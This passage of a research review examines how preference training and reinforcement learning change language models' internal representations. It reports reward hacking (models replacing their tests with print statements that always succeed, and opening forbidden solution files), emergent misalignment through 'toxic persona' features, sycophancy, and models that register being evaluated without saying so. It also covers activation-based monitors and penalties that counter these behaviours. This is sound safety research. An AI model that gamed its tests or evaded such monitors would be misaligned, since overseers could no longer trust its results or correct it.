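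This comparison somewhat favors the probe, though, because a probe learns from thousands of answers marked right or wrong, while the stated confidence gets no such correction. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) corrects for this by fitting a simple curve that rescales every confidence score to match observed accuracy. After rescaling, confidence computed from the model's outputs had the lowest ECE, ahead of the probes. The linear probe still did slightly better on the Brier score (0.184 against 0.187), which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Much of the distortion can thus be a matter of scale, with confidence scores that are too high but still rank answers sensibly.

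*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* finds that its probe is poor at choosing among several answers. A probe could be well calibrated just by detecting how hard a question is, without detecting which answer is right.

These studies show that trained models contain a better estimate than they express. They don't show that preference training left the estimate unchanged, which would require fitting the same probe on the same questions before and after training. The closest evidence is in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), which rewarded a model for justified confidence and penalized confident errors. Training appeared to make a late adjustment to how the model turns an existing signal into a stated number, and the paper concludes that the pretrained model already had this signal.

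If so, developers can repair the stated number without teaching the model anything new about its own reliability. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one gives no reason to admit doubt, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) notes that standard reinforcement learning often erodes calibration. Some researchers therefore add a penalty based on the Brier score. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence c, the expected penalty is

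p · (1 − c)² + (1 − p) · c²

which is smallest when c equals p. Under this reward, the honest number is also the one that pays best. Another repair is to have the model learn from its own probe. The researchers behind *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* replace the confidence in the model's written answers with the probe's score, discard answers whose wording no longer fits, and fine-tune on the rest.

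### Sharper vision from preference training

The cases so far range from preserving a representation to bypassing or rewriting it. In *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2025) report a representation that preference training appears to improve. They studied models that answer questions about images. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, which a language model takes as input along with the question. Training on the answers can send a gradient back into the encoder.

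The researchers built each model the same way, then trained it with either SFT or DPO on the same 20,000 images and questions. They then froze the vision encoder and tested it without the language model. In one test, they trained a linear classifier to name the main object in ImageNet pictures. In another, they trained a small network to label each patch of an image by the object it belongs to. To check whether the result held for other reward methods, they repeated the comparison with GRPO on a different model.

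| Model | Training | Objects named correctly (%) | Patches labelled correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B with SigLIP2-L | SFT | 48.5 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B with SigLIP2-L | DPO | 50.5 | 30.9 |
| QwenVL-2.5-3B | SFT | 52.0 | 33.7 |
| QwenVL-2.5-3B | GRPO | 53.9 | 35.5 |

The two-point gain on ImageNet is modest, but neither DPO nor GRPO trained the encoder to name objects. Results from the complete models are also consistent with a better encoder. With the same encoder size, DPO beat SFT by 4.2 points on questions about charts and printed text, and by much less on questions that depend mainly on knowledge.

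The likely reason is the contrast between the two answers. In one training pair, both answers mention curtains on the window, but the preferred one describes a floral pattern and the rejected one calls them white. Much of what the answers share cancels in the DPO gradient, which leaves the visual detail that separates them. SFT also trains the model on every word it could have guessed without seeing the image. When Song and colleagues mapped where the gradient entered the encoder, the DPO signal was concentrated on the parts of the image relevant to the question, while the SFT signal was more scattered. The maps cover only a handful of examples, and this explanation doesn't obviously apply to GRPO, which has no such pairs.

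Two results suggest that DPO improves the encoder, rather than merely degrading it less than SFT does. First, as the researchers increased the training data from 3,000 to 40,000 examples, ImageNet accuracy improved under DPO but not under SFT. Second, they froze the encoders and attached each one to a fresh language model. The average score on 16 benchmarks was 52.4 with an untouched SigLIP2 encoder, 54.6 with one that had gone through the first stage of training and then SFT, and 55.6 with one that had DPO in place of SFT. Training with a language model helped in both cases, and using DPO instead of SFT accounts for about a third of the total gain.

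DPO also had more information to learn from, because the SFT runs didn't include the rejected answers. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving SFT some negative examples too. On data chosen to suit SFT, DPO's lead on the benchmarks shrank from 1.9 points to between 0.8 and 1.2. The study is good evidence that training on contrasting answers can sharpen a representation several steps removed from the output. It is still unclear whether the improvement came from the DPO loss or from the extra information in the pairs.

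### Which tools still work after training

Interpretability tools are expensive to build, and companies retrain their models often. A team that has fitted probes and feature dictionaries on a base model would like to reuse them on the chat model.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on a base model mostly transfer to its chat version, judged by how well they reconstruct the chat model's activations. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) replaced activations in the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B with reconstructions from a base-model SAE, then measured how much worse each model predicted web text. Loss rose by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model, a difference of less than 3 percent. Both increases are large, however, so this SAE left out a good deal of what either model uses.

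*Gemma Scope* (2024), which released a large collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, also found that SAEs trained on base models work on chat models. The reconstructions looked worse when judged by the activations than by the model's predictions. The paper suggests that fine-tuning mainly changes the strength of existing features and adds some new chat features that matter little for predicting the next token. A base SAE would miss these new features, which may be the ones a safety team cares about.

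A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can score well on average and still fit poorly on the concept that post-training changed most, as happened with refusal. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared base SAEs for Gemma with versions trained further on chat data. The two did about equally well on the usual loss, but the base SAEs reconstructed the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86, against 0.98 for the chat versions. Squaring these figures gives the share of the direction that each SAE captures, so the base SAEs missed about 26 percent of it and the chat SAEs about 4 percent.

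Layer depth also matters. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studied a language model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. SAEs trained on the base model also worked on the instruction-tuned version at every layer tested except the deepest. This agrees with the calibration probes, which did best in the middle layers.

The safest tools to carry over are therefore those that read general content, such as the truth of a statement, from the middle of the network. Tools need refitting on the finished model if they read the last layers or anything post-training was meant to change, such as refusal. Even a general probe should be checked on labelled examples after each round of training, because drift can make it fail while the network still encodes the information.

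The question matters more as developers turn to internal activity to monitor their models. According to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in this direction because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so a monitor that reads only the written reasoning may miss problems. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read the activations directly.

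In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translate a model's activations into ordinary language. They train two copies of the model. The first turns an activation vector into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

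Both copies learn from the activations of one version of the model, so training the model further could make their descriptions less accurate. Their advantage over an ordinary probe is that their reconstruction error can be measured without labels and should rise if the activations drift. But that error is averaged over everything the activations contain, so one important concept could change while the average barely moved, as with the refusal direction in the base SAEs.

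## What changes inside when the reward is flawed or incomplete

Developers most need to monitor a model when its training reward has led it to learn something they didn't want. This can happen because a shortcut earns reward as readily as the intended work, or because the reward leaves out something people care about, such as whether they can follow the model's reasoning. Reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend, might damage a model's representations, or it might only involve using sound representations badly. A better reward might be enough to correct the bad use, but a damaged model would have to relearn what it lost.

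### A model that rewrites its own tests

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, let two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, edit the function that tested their code. They trained both with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. A program earned a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. Nothing in the prompt suggested editing the tests.

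Both models tried editing the tests from the first step but mostly failed, because they wrote new tests that their own programs could not pass. After about ten steps they turned to solving the problems, but few of their solutions were correct. From about step 25 they went back to editing the tests, this time replacing them with print statements that always succeed. The same sequence appeared with all five random seeds. It seems to depend on how rarely the models earned reward by solving problems honestly. On easier problems, Phi kept solving them honestly, though Llama still went back to editing the tests. When the researchers limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, both models went back to editing sooner.

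For each of three concepts (taking shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated), Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences, none of them about code. In one pair, one sentence describes closing support tickets without fixing anything, to raise a score, and the other describes fixing the underlying problem. For each concept, they fitted a difference-of-means direction to 60 pairs, and it ranked all 20 remaining pairs correctly. They refitted the directions on a model that had trained without access to the tests and on one that had learned to hack. Every refitted direction had a cosine of at least 0.99 with the original, so none had rotated by more than about 8 degrees.

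As the hacking rate rose, the models' activations moved along the shortcut direction, raising the average shortcut score of their answers. The score stayed flat in runs without access to the tests. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the shortcut score rated 97 at separating hacking answers from the rest, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style rated 51 to 57. Deception scores rose only slightly, and evaluation awareness rose clearly in only one of the two models.

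The three concepts look intact, as the truth direction did after ordinary post-training. But the cosines come from general sentences, so they are weak evidence about how training changed the representation of code. The score may also have risen partly because the text being scored changed, since a program that replaces its tests with print statements might score just as high in the original model.

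Much of the models' programming ability survived too. Without access to the tests, the hacking Phi solved only 1.2 percent of new LeetCode problems, compared with 15.2 percent for a Phi that had never had access. On HumanEval, a different set of programming problems, the hacking Phi solved 57.3 percent and the other 68.2 percent. Since the hacking Phi could still program, much of its drop on LeetCode is probably a habit tied to the kind of problem on which it learned to cheat.

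### A turn in the weight updates

Measurements of the weights appear to support a different conclusion. Cai and colleagues found that in ordinary reinforcement learning, the leading component of the weight change follows a nearly straight path. They could therefore extrapolate the final update from early checkpoints, which made training up to 2.5 times faster and kept over 96 percent of the reasoning performance. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked whether reward hacking disturbs this path.

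Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt that let the model earn the reward without doing the mathematics. At each checkpoint, they subtracted the starting weights from the current ones and found the output direction along which the difference acts most strongly. They compared this direction at steps 20 and 80. In a clean run, the similarity averaged about 0.8 for nearly every type of weight matrix. In a hacking run, it was roughly 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1.

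Deng and colleagues interpret the turn as a departure from the model's natural learning path. The timing suggests a simpler explanation, that any run that learns one thing and then another might turn in the same way. Ordinary training on these problems came close to the maximum proxy reward, which has the loophole, within about 50 steps, so steps 20 and 80 probably fall on either side of the switch from mathematics to cheating. A run that switched between two tasks without loopholes would be a good control.

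Their remedy is to keep the updates from turning. They first train the model for a few supervised steps on clean data and record the K leading output directions of the weight change. During reinforcement learning, they replace each gradient G with

G′ = U Λ Uᵀ G

where the columns of U are the trusted directions and Λ weights each one by its share of the clean update. The table gives the true reward, measured on problems without the loophole. Sharpness-aware training, which looks for flatter regions of the loss, did best among the existing methods they tried.

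| Method | Peak | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| Sharpness-aware training | 0.525 | 0.440 | 0.000 |
| Trusted directions, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Trusted directions, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Trusted directions, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The runs peak at similar levels, so the main benefit is that the model keeps the gains that ordinary training later loses. The proxy reward stayed below the hacking level for all 400 steps with one trusted direction, while with five or ten, hacking did not appear for about 200 steps. Part of the delay may come from slower learning, because the projection discards most of each gradient and shrinks the rest. A run with a lower learning rate would show how much of the delay this explains.

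### How a concept can stay put while the updates turn

The two findings come from different models and tasks, but they could both hold in a single network. A concept direction describes how the network represents certain sentences, while an update direction describes what training has added to the weights. Suppose a layer adds its output to its input, and training adds σ · u · vᵀ to the layer's weight matrix, where u and v have length one. An activation h then moves by an extra

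σ · (v · h) · u

and a concept direction d, being a difference between activations, moves by σ · (v · d) · u. Let d have length one, σ be 0.5, v · d be 0.1 and u · d be 0.5. The concept direction moves by only 0.05 and keeps a cosine of 0.999 with its old self. If a coding prompt has v · h = 4, its activation moves by 2 along u, which raises its score on the concept by 1. The vector u could also swing widely between two checkpoints without turning d much, because v · d is small. Training would then have changed which inputs trigger the shortcut representation, and left the representation itself alone.

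This shows only that the results are compatible, but a study of a larger model makes the account more credible. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) built a monitor for reward hacking in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at a stage when the model almost never hacked. A separate language model wrote examples of exploiting a coding test, of considering the exploit but solving the task honestly, and of solving it honestly from the start. The researchers ran GPT-OSS on these texts and trained the monitor on its activations. They then applied the monitor, unchanged, to a version of the model that had learned to hack during 360 steps of reinforcement learning.

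The monitor scored 0.995 out of a possible 1 at separating hacking tokens from honest ones. Among 553 answers, it flagged every hacked one and raised 14 false alarms, though ten of those did contain reasoning about an exploit. The original model therefore already represented the difference between using an exploit and rejecting it, and training left that representation similar enough for the old monitor to work.

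Ustaomeroglu and Qu also changed the hacking model's activations as it wrote, pushing them towards a lower hacking score. On 64 problems, detected hacking fell from 37.5 percent to zero. The model kept all 12 of its honest passes and gained two more, so it had not lost its ability to solve those problems. However, more of its responses ended without an answer.

### Misbehaviour that spreads beyond the task

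A flawed reward can also change how a model behaves on tasks the reward never covered. Betley and colleagues found that supervised training to write insecure code made GPT-4o give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with a reward. At OpenAI, they trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded insecure code or wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance. As training went on, the model gave more malicious or unethical answers on a set of 44 test prompts.

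The spread was greater in a version of o3-mini that had received no safety training, probably because such a model produces bad behaviour more often, which gives the reward more of it to reinforce. In the supervised experiments, earlier safety training made no meaningful difference.

A reward also conveys far less information than a written answer to copy, so Wang and colleagues suspect that general misalignment is easy to specify because the model already represents it. The models' written reasoning also suggests this. The original o3-mini often mentioned its role as ChatGPT, while the models trained on bad rewards sometimes named another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

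The researchers examined the internal activations of GPT-4o models that had undergone supervised fine-tuning on wrong answers. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the original GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. They ranked the features by how much more active each became after fine-tuning, then steered with the top 1,000. Ten of them strongly controlled misalignment. Adding the most effective one, a "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

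*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those for safety and the assistant's identity. Steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

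These results suggest that training changed how the model uses its existing features rather than damaging them. The ease of repair also supports this, since 200 harmless examples were enough to completely remove the misalignment GPT-4o developed after training on insecure code. But a dictionary fitted to pretraining text would miss any features that later training created. The internal evidence also comes from models trained by supervised learning. For the o3-mini runs, which used a reward, Wang and colleagues report only answers and written reasoning, so a persona feature is a likely but untested explanation of the reward's effect.

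In the o3-mini runs, the grader was designed to reward bad answers. Wu and Tang cite a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, as showing that reward hacking can itself lead to emergent misalignment, which is more worrying because it doesn't require such a grader. Wang and colleagues saw a narrower effect when models hacked real coding tasks, where deception and sabotage of oversight increased but broad misalignment did not appear.

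### Which behaviours a reward multiplies

Whether a hack takes over depends on how common it is at the start and how much better it pays than the alternatives. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) expresses this in a formula for GRPO. If a behaviour occurs in a share π of answers and those answers have an average advantage Ā, each batch raises the behaviour's log-weight by

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

where κη is a constant of the training recipe. Suppose the behaviour earns g standard deviations more than the alternatives. Advantages within a group average zero, so Ā is g · (1 − π), and growth is proportional to g · π · (1 − π). Like a rare correct answer, a rare exploit therefore spreads slowly at first and then very quickly. The report's developers found that behaviour after supervised fine-tuning predicted behaviour after reinforcement learning, but that its prevalence could change dramatically.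 Adding the advantage improved the prediction.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a more general account of why some traits become common during training. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake. If 1,000 batches are spread evenly over 100 environments, ten batches reinforce a trick that works in one environment, while all 1,000 can reinforce a habit of working out what the grader rewards. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis that sufficiently diverse training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

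This prediction is about behaviour and leaves open whether a general reward-seeking strategy would build on existing features, as misaligned personas seem to, or need new ones. The behavioural evidence is also mixed. In an earlier experiment, Apollo Research and OpenAI taught checkpoints of o3 that the grader's preferences differed from those of users or developers, and later checkpoints favoured the grader's preferences more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and found no such effect.

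### Wording that the reward ignores

RLVR usually checks only the final answer. If z is the written reasoning and y* the correct answer, the expected reward is

R = Σ π(z) · π(y*|z)

with the sum over every possible z. The wording matters only through its effect on the answer. For wording unrelated to success, the pushes from training average to zero, and only chance variation remains. Supervised training, in contrast, penalizes any departure from the reasoning in the dataset.

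Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study how models gradually move away from ordinary human language. They measure this drift as KL divergence from human text and prove that it has an upper limit under supervised training but none under RLVR. The theorem shows that drift is possible, not that it will happen, and training on a model's own samples tends to keep it close to where it started. Sullivan and Koller suggest that drift occurs mainly when a model can't already do the task and has to find new behaviour.

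The researchers trained three small base models on school-level word problems, with five seeds for each method. To measure legibility, they cut each chain of reasoning at ten points and gave each fragment, without the question, to three other small models, which had to guess the final answer. In the last two columns of the table, a negative number means reasoning was harder to follow after RLVR than after supervised training. For the last column, the models guessing the answer were other runs of the same model, trained with the same method.

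| Model | Accuracy before | After RLVR | After supervised training | Legibility to other models | Legibility to sibling runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

Before training, Qwen could already solve most of the problems it would solve afterward, and it mainly had to learn to stop after answering. Its reasoning stayed as readable as under supervised training. Llama and Gemma had more to learn, and their reasoning was harder to follow even when Sullivan and Koller compared checkpoints of similar accuracy. For example, one Llama model wrote about the cost of a dog instead of the cost of grooming it. Runs of the same model were also worse at reading each other's reasoning, as would be expected if each had drifted in its own direction.

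The pattern fits the hypothesis, but it rests on three models and one dataset. Supervised training on clear written solutions probably made the reasoning easier to follow than it was at the start, and that improvement may account for some of the gap. The test also covers only text, and a word used in an odd sense could come from either a changed representation or an unusual word choice for an unchanged one.

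Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift limits the reward a model can reach, and they conclude that keeping reasoning readable may reduce performance in the most advanced models. The proof doesn't establish this, because their measure of drift, a divergence, counts the answer as well as the reasoning. Suppose people get a yes-or-no problem right half the time. A model that keeps perfectly human reasoning but answers correctly 99 percent of the time has a divergence of 1.6, and at 99.99 percent it has 3.9. The divergence grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100 percent, even though the reasoning doesn't change. They reply that on problems beyond human ability, human-like reasoning would lead to wrong answers, so its wording or its meaning must change. But a new argument can still be written in plain English. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning,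 provides better evidence that readability can reduce performance. Its developers reduced the mixing with a penalty, and performance fell.

### Rewards that read the hidden layers

If a model represents a shortcut clearly while taking it, developers can use that signal in the reward. Wu and Tang do this with their shortcut direction. They standardize the shortcut scores within each group of answers and, for any answer with an above-average score z, change the reward r to

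r′ = r · (1 − α · σ(z))

before GRPO computes advantages. With α at 1, an answer one standard deviation above average keeps 0.94 of a reward of 3.5. With α at 2, its reward becomes −1.6, and no above-average answer keeps a positive reward. This probably explains why Phi's hacking rate was still 84.0 percent at the lower setting and 24.9 percent at the higher one.

| Training | Phi: hacking | Phi: LeetCode solved | Llama: hacking | Llama: LeetCode solved |
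|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Shortcut direction removed while writing | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Penalty from the shortcut score | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No access to the tests | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The internal score did best, but a judge that only read the answers came close. According to the paper, the score comes from the last token of the prompt, but all answers in a group share that token, so they would all get the same score. The score is presumably computed from the answers themselves.

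Fel, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire suppressed hacking almost completely in a different setting (*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, 2026). Qwen3.5-9B had to combine numbers to reach a target within a stated range. A file contained the exact target, but the instructions forbade opening it. The model could also earn full reward honestly by noticing that the target was always the lowest number in the range. Under ordinary GRPO, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15 to 100 percent within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared.

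The researchers then scored each attempt by its strongest activation along a direction for hacking and subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. Peeking nearly vanished within about ten updates, and honest solving reached 96 to 98 percent. A random direction had no such effect. Discarding attempts that involved peeking worked in only one of three runs, perhaps because it removes the reward for peeking but doesn't penalize it.

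The effect carried over to chess puzzles, which the models had not trained on and which came with a forbidden solution file. The original model looked at the file in 30 percent of the puzzles and solved 26 percent honestly. After ordinary GRPO on the number game, it looked at the file in 99 percent. Models trained with the internal score in the reward looked at the file in at most 0.4 percent and solved 48 to 71 percent honestly. The best chess result came from a score that a separate, frozen model computed by reading the attempts.

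An internal score can even serve as the whole reward. When Fel and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct only to avoid a harmfulness direction, with a penalty for drifting from a teacher model, its harmfulness score on one benchmark fell from 0.70 to 0.01, but the share of held-out safe prompts it answered also fell, from 91 to 67 percent.

Sometimes a flaw is spread too thinly across the training data to remove. OLMo 3 becomes more sycophantic during DPO, giving up correct answers when a user objects, although a language-model judge found sycophancy in less than 1 percent of the training examples. Filtering the data helped little. Fel and colleagues penalized the model when its preference between two answers depended on a sycophancy direction. In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, this kept sycophancy at its pre-DPO level and preserved the other gains from DPO. A probe could still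 detect sycophancy in the activations, so the penalty changed what the model used without erasing the concept.

Longer runs are a harder test because suppressed behaviour can return. Ustaomeroglu and Qu included their monitor in the reward and trained GPT-OSS-20B for 720 steps, twice as long as the run that produced the hacking model. Hacking stayed near zero with all three seeds, and the model passed more tests honestly than it did before training or after training without the monitor. A plain linear probe worked about as well, so a single fixed direction may be enough to monitor this kind of hacking. However, training against an internal reading may make it less reliable.
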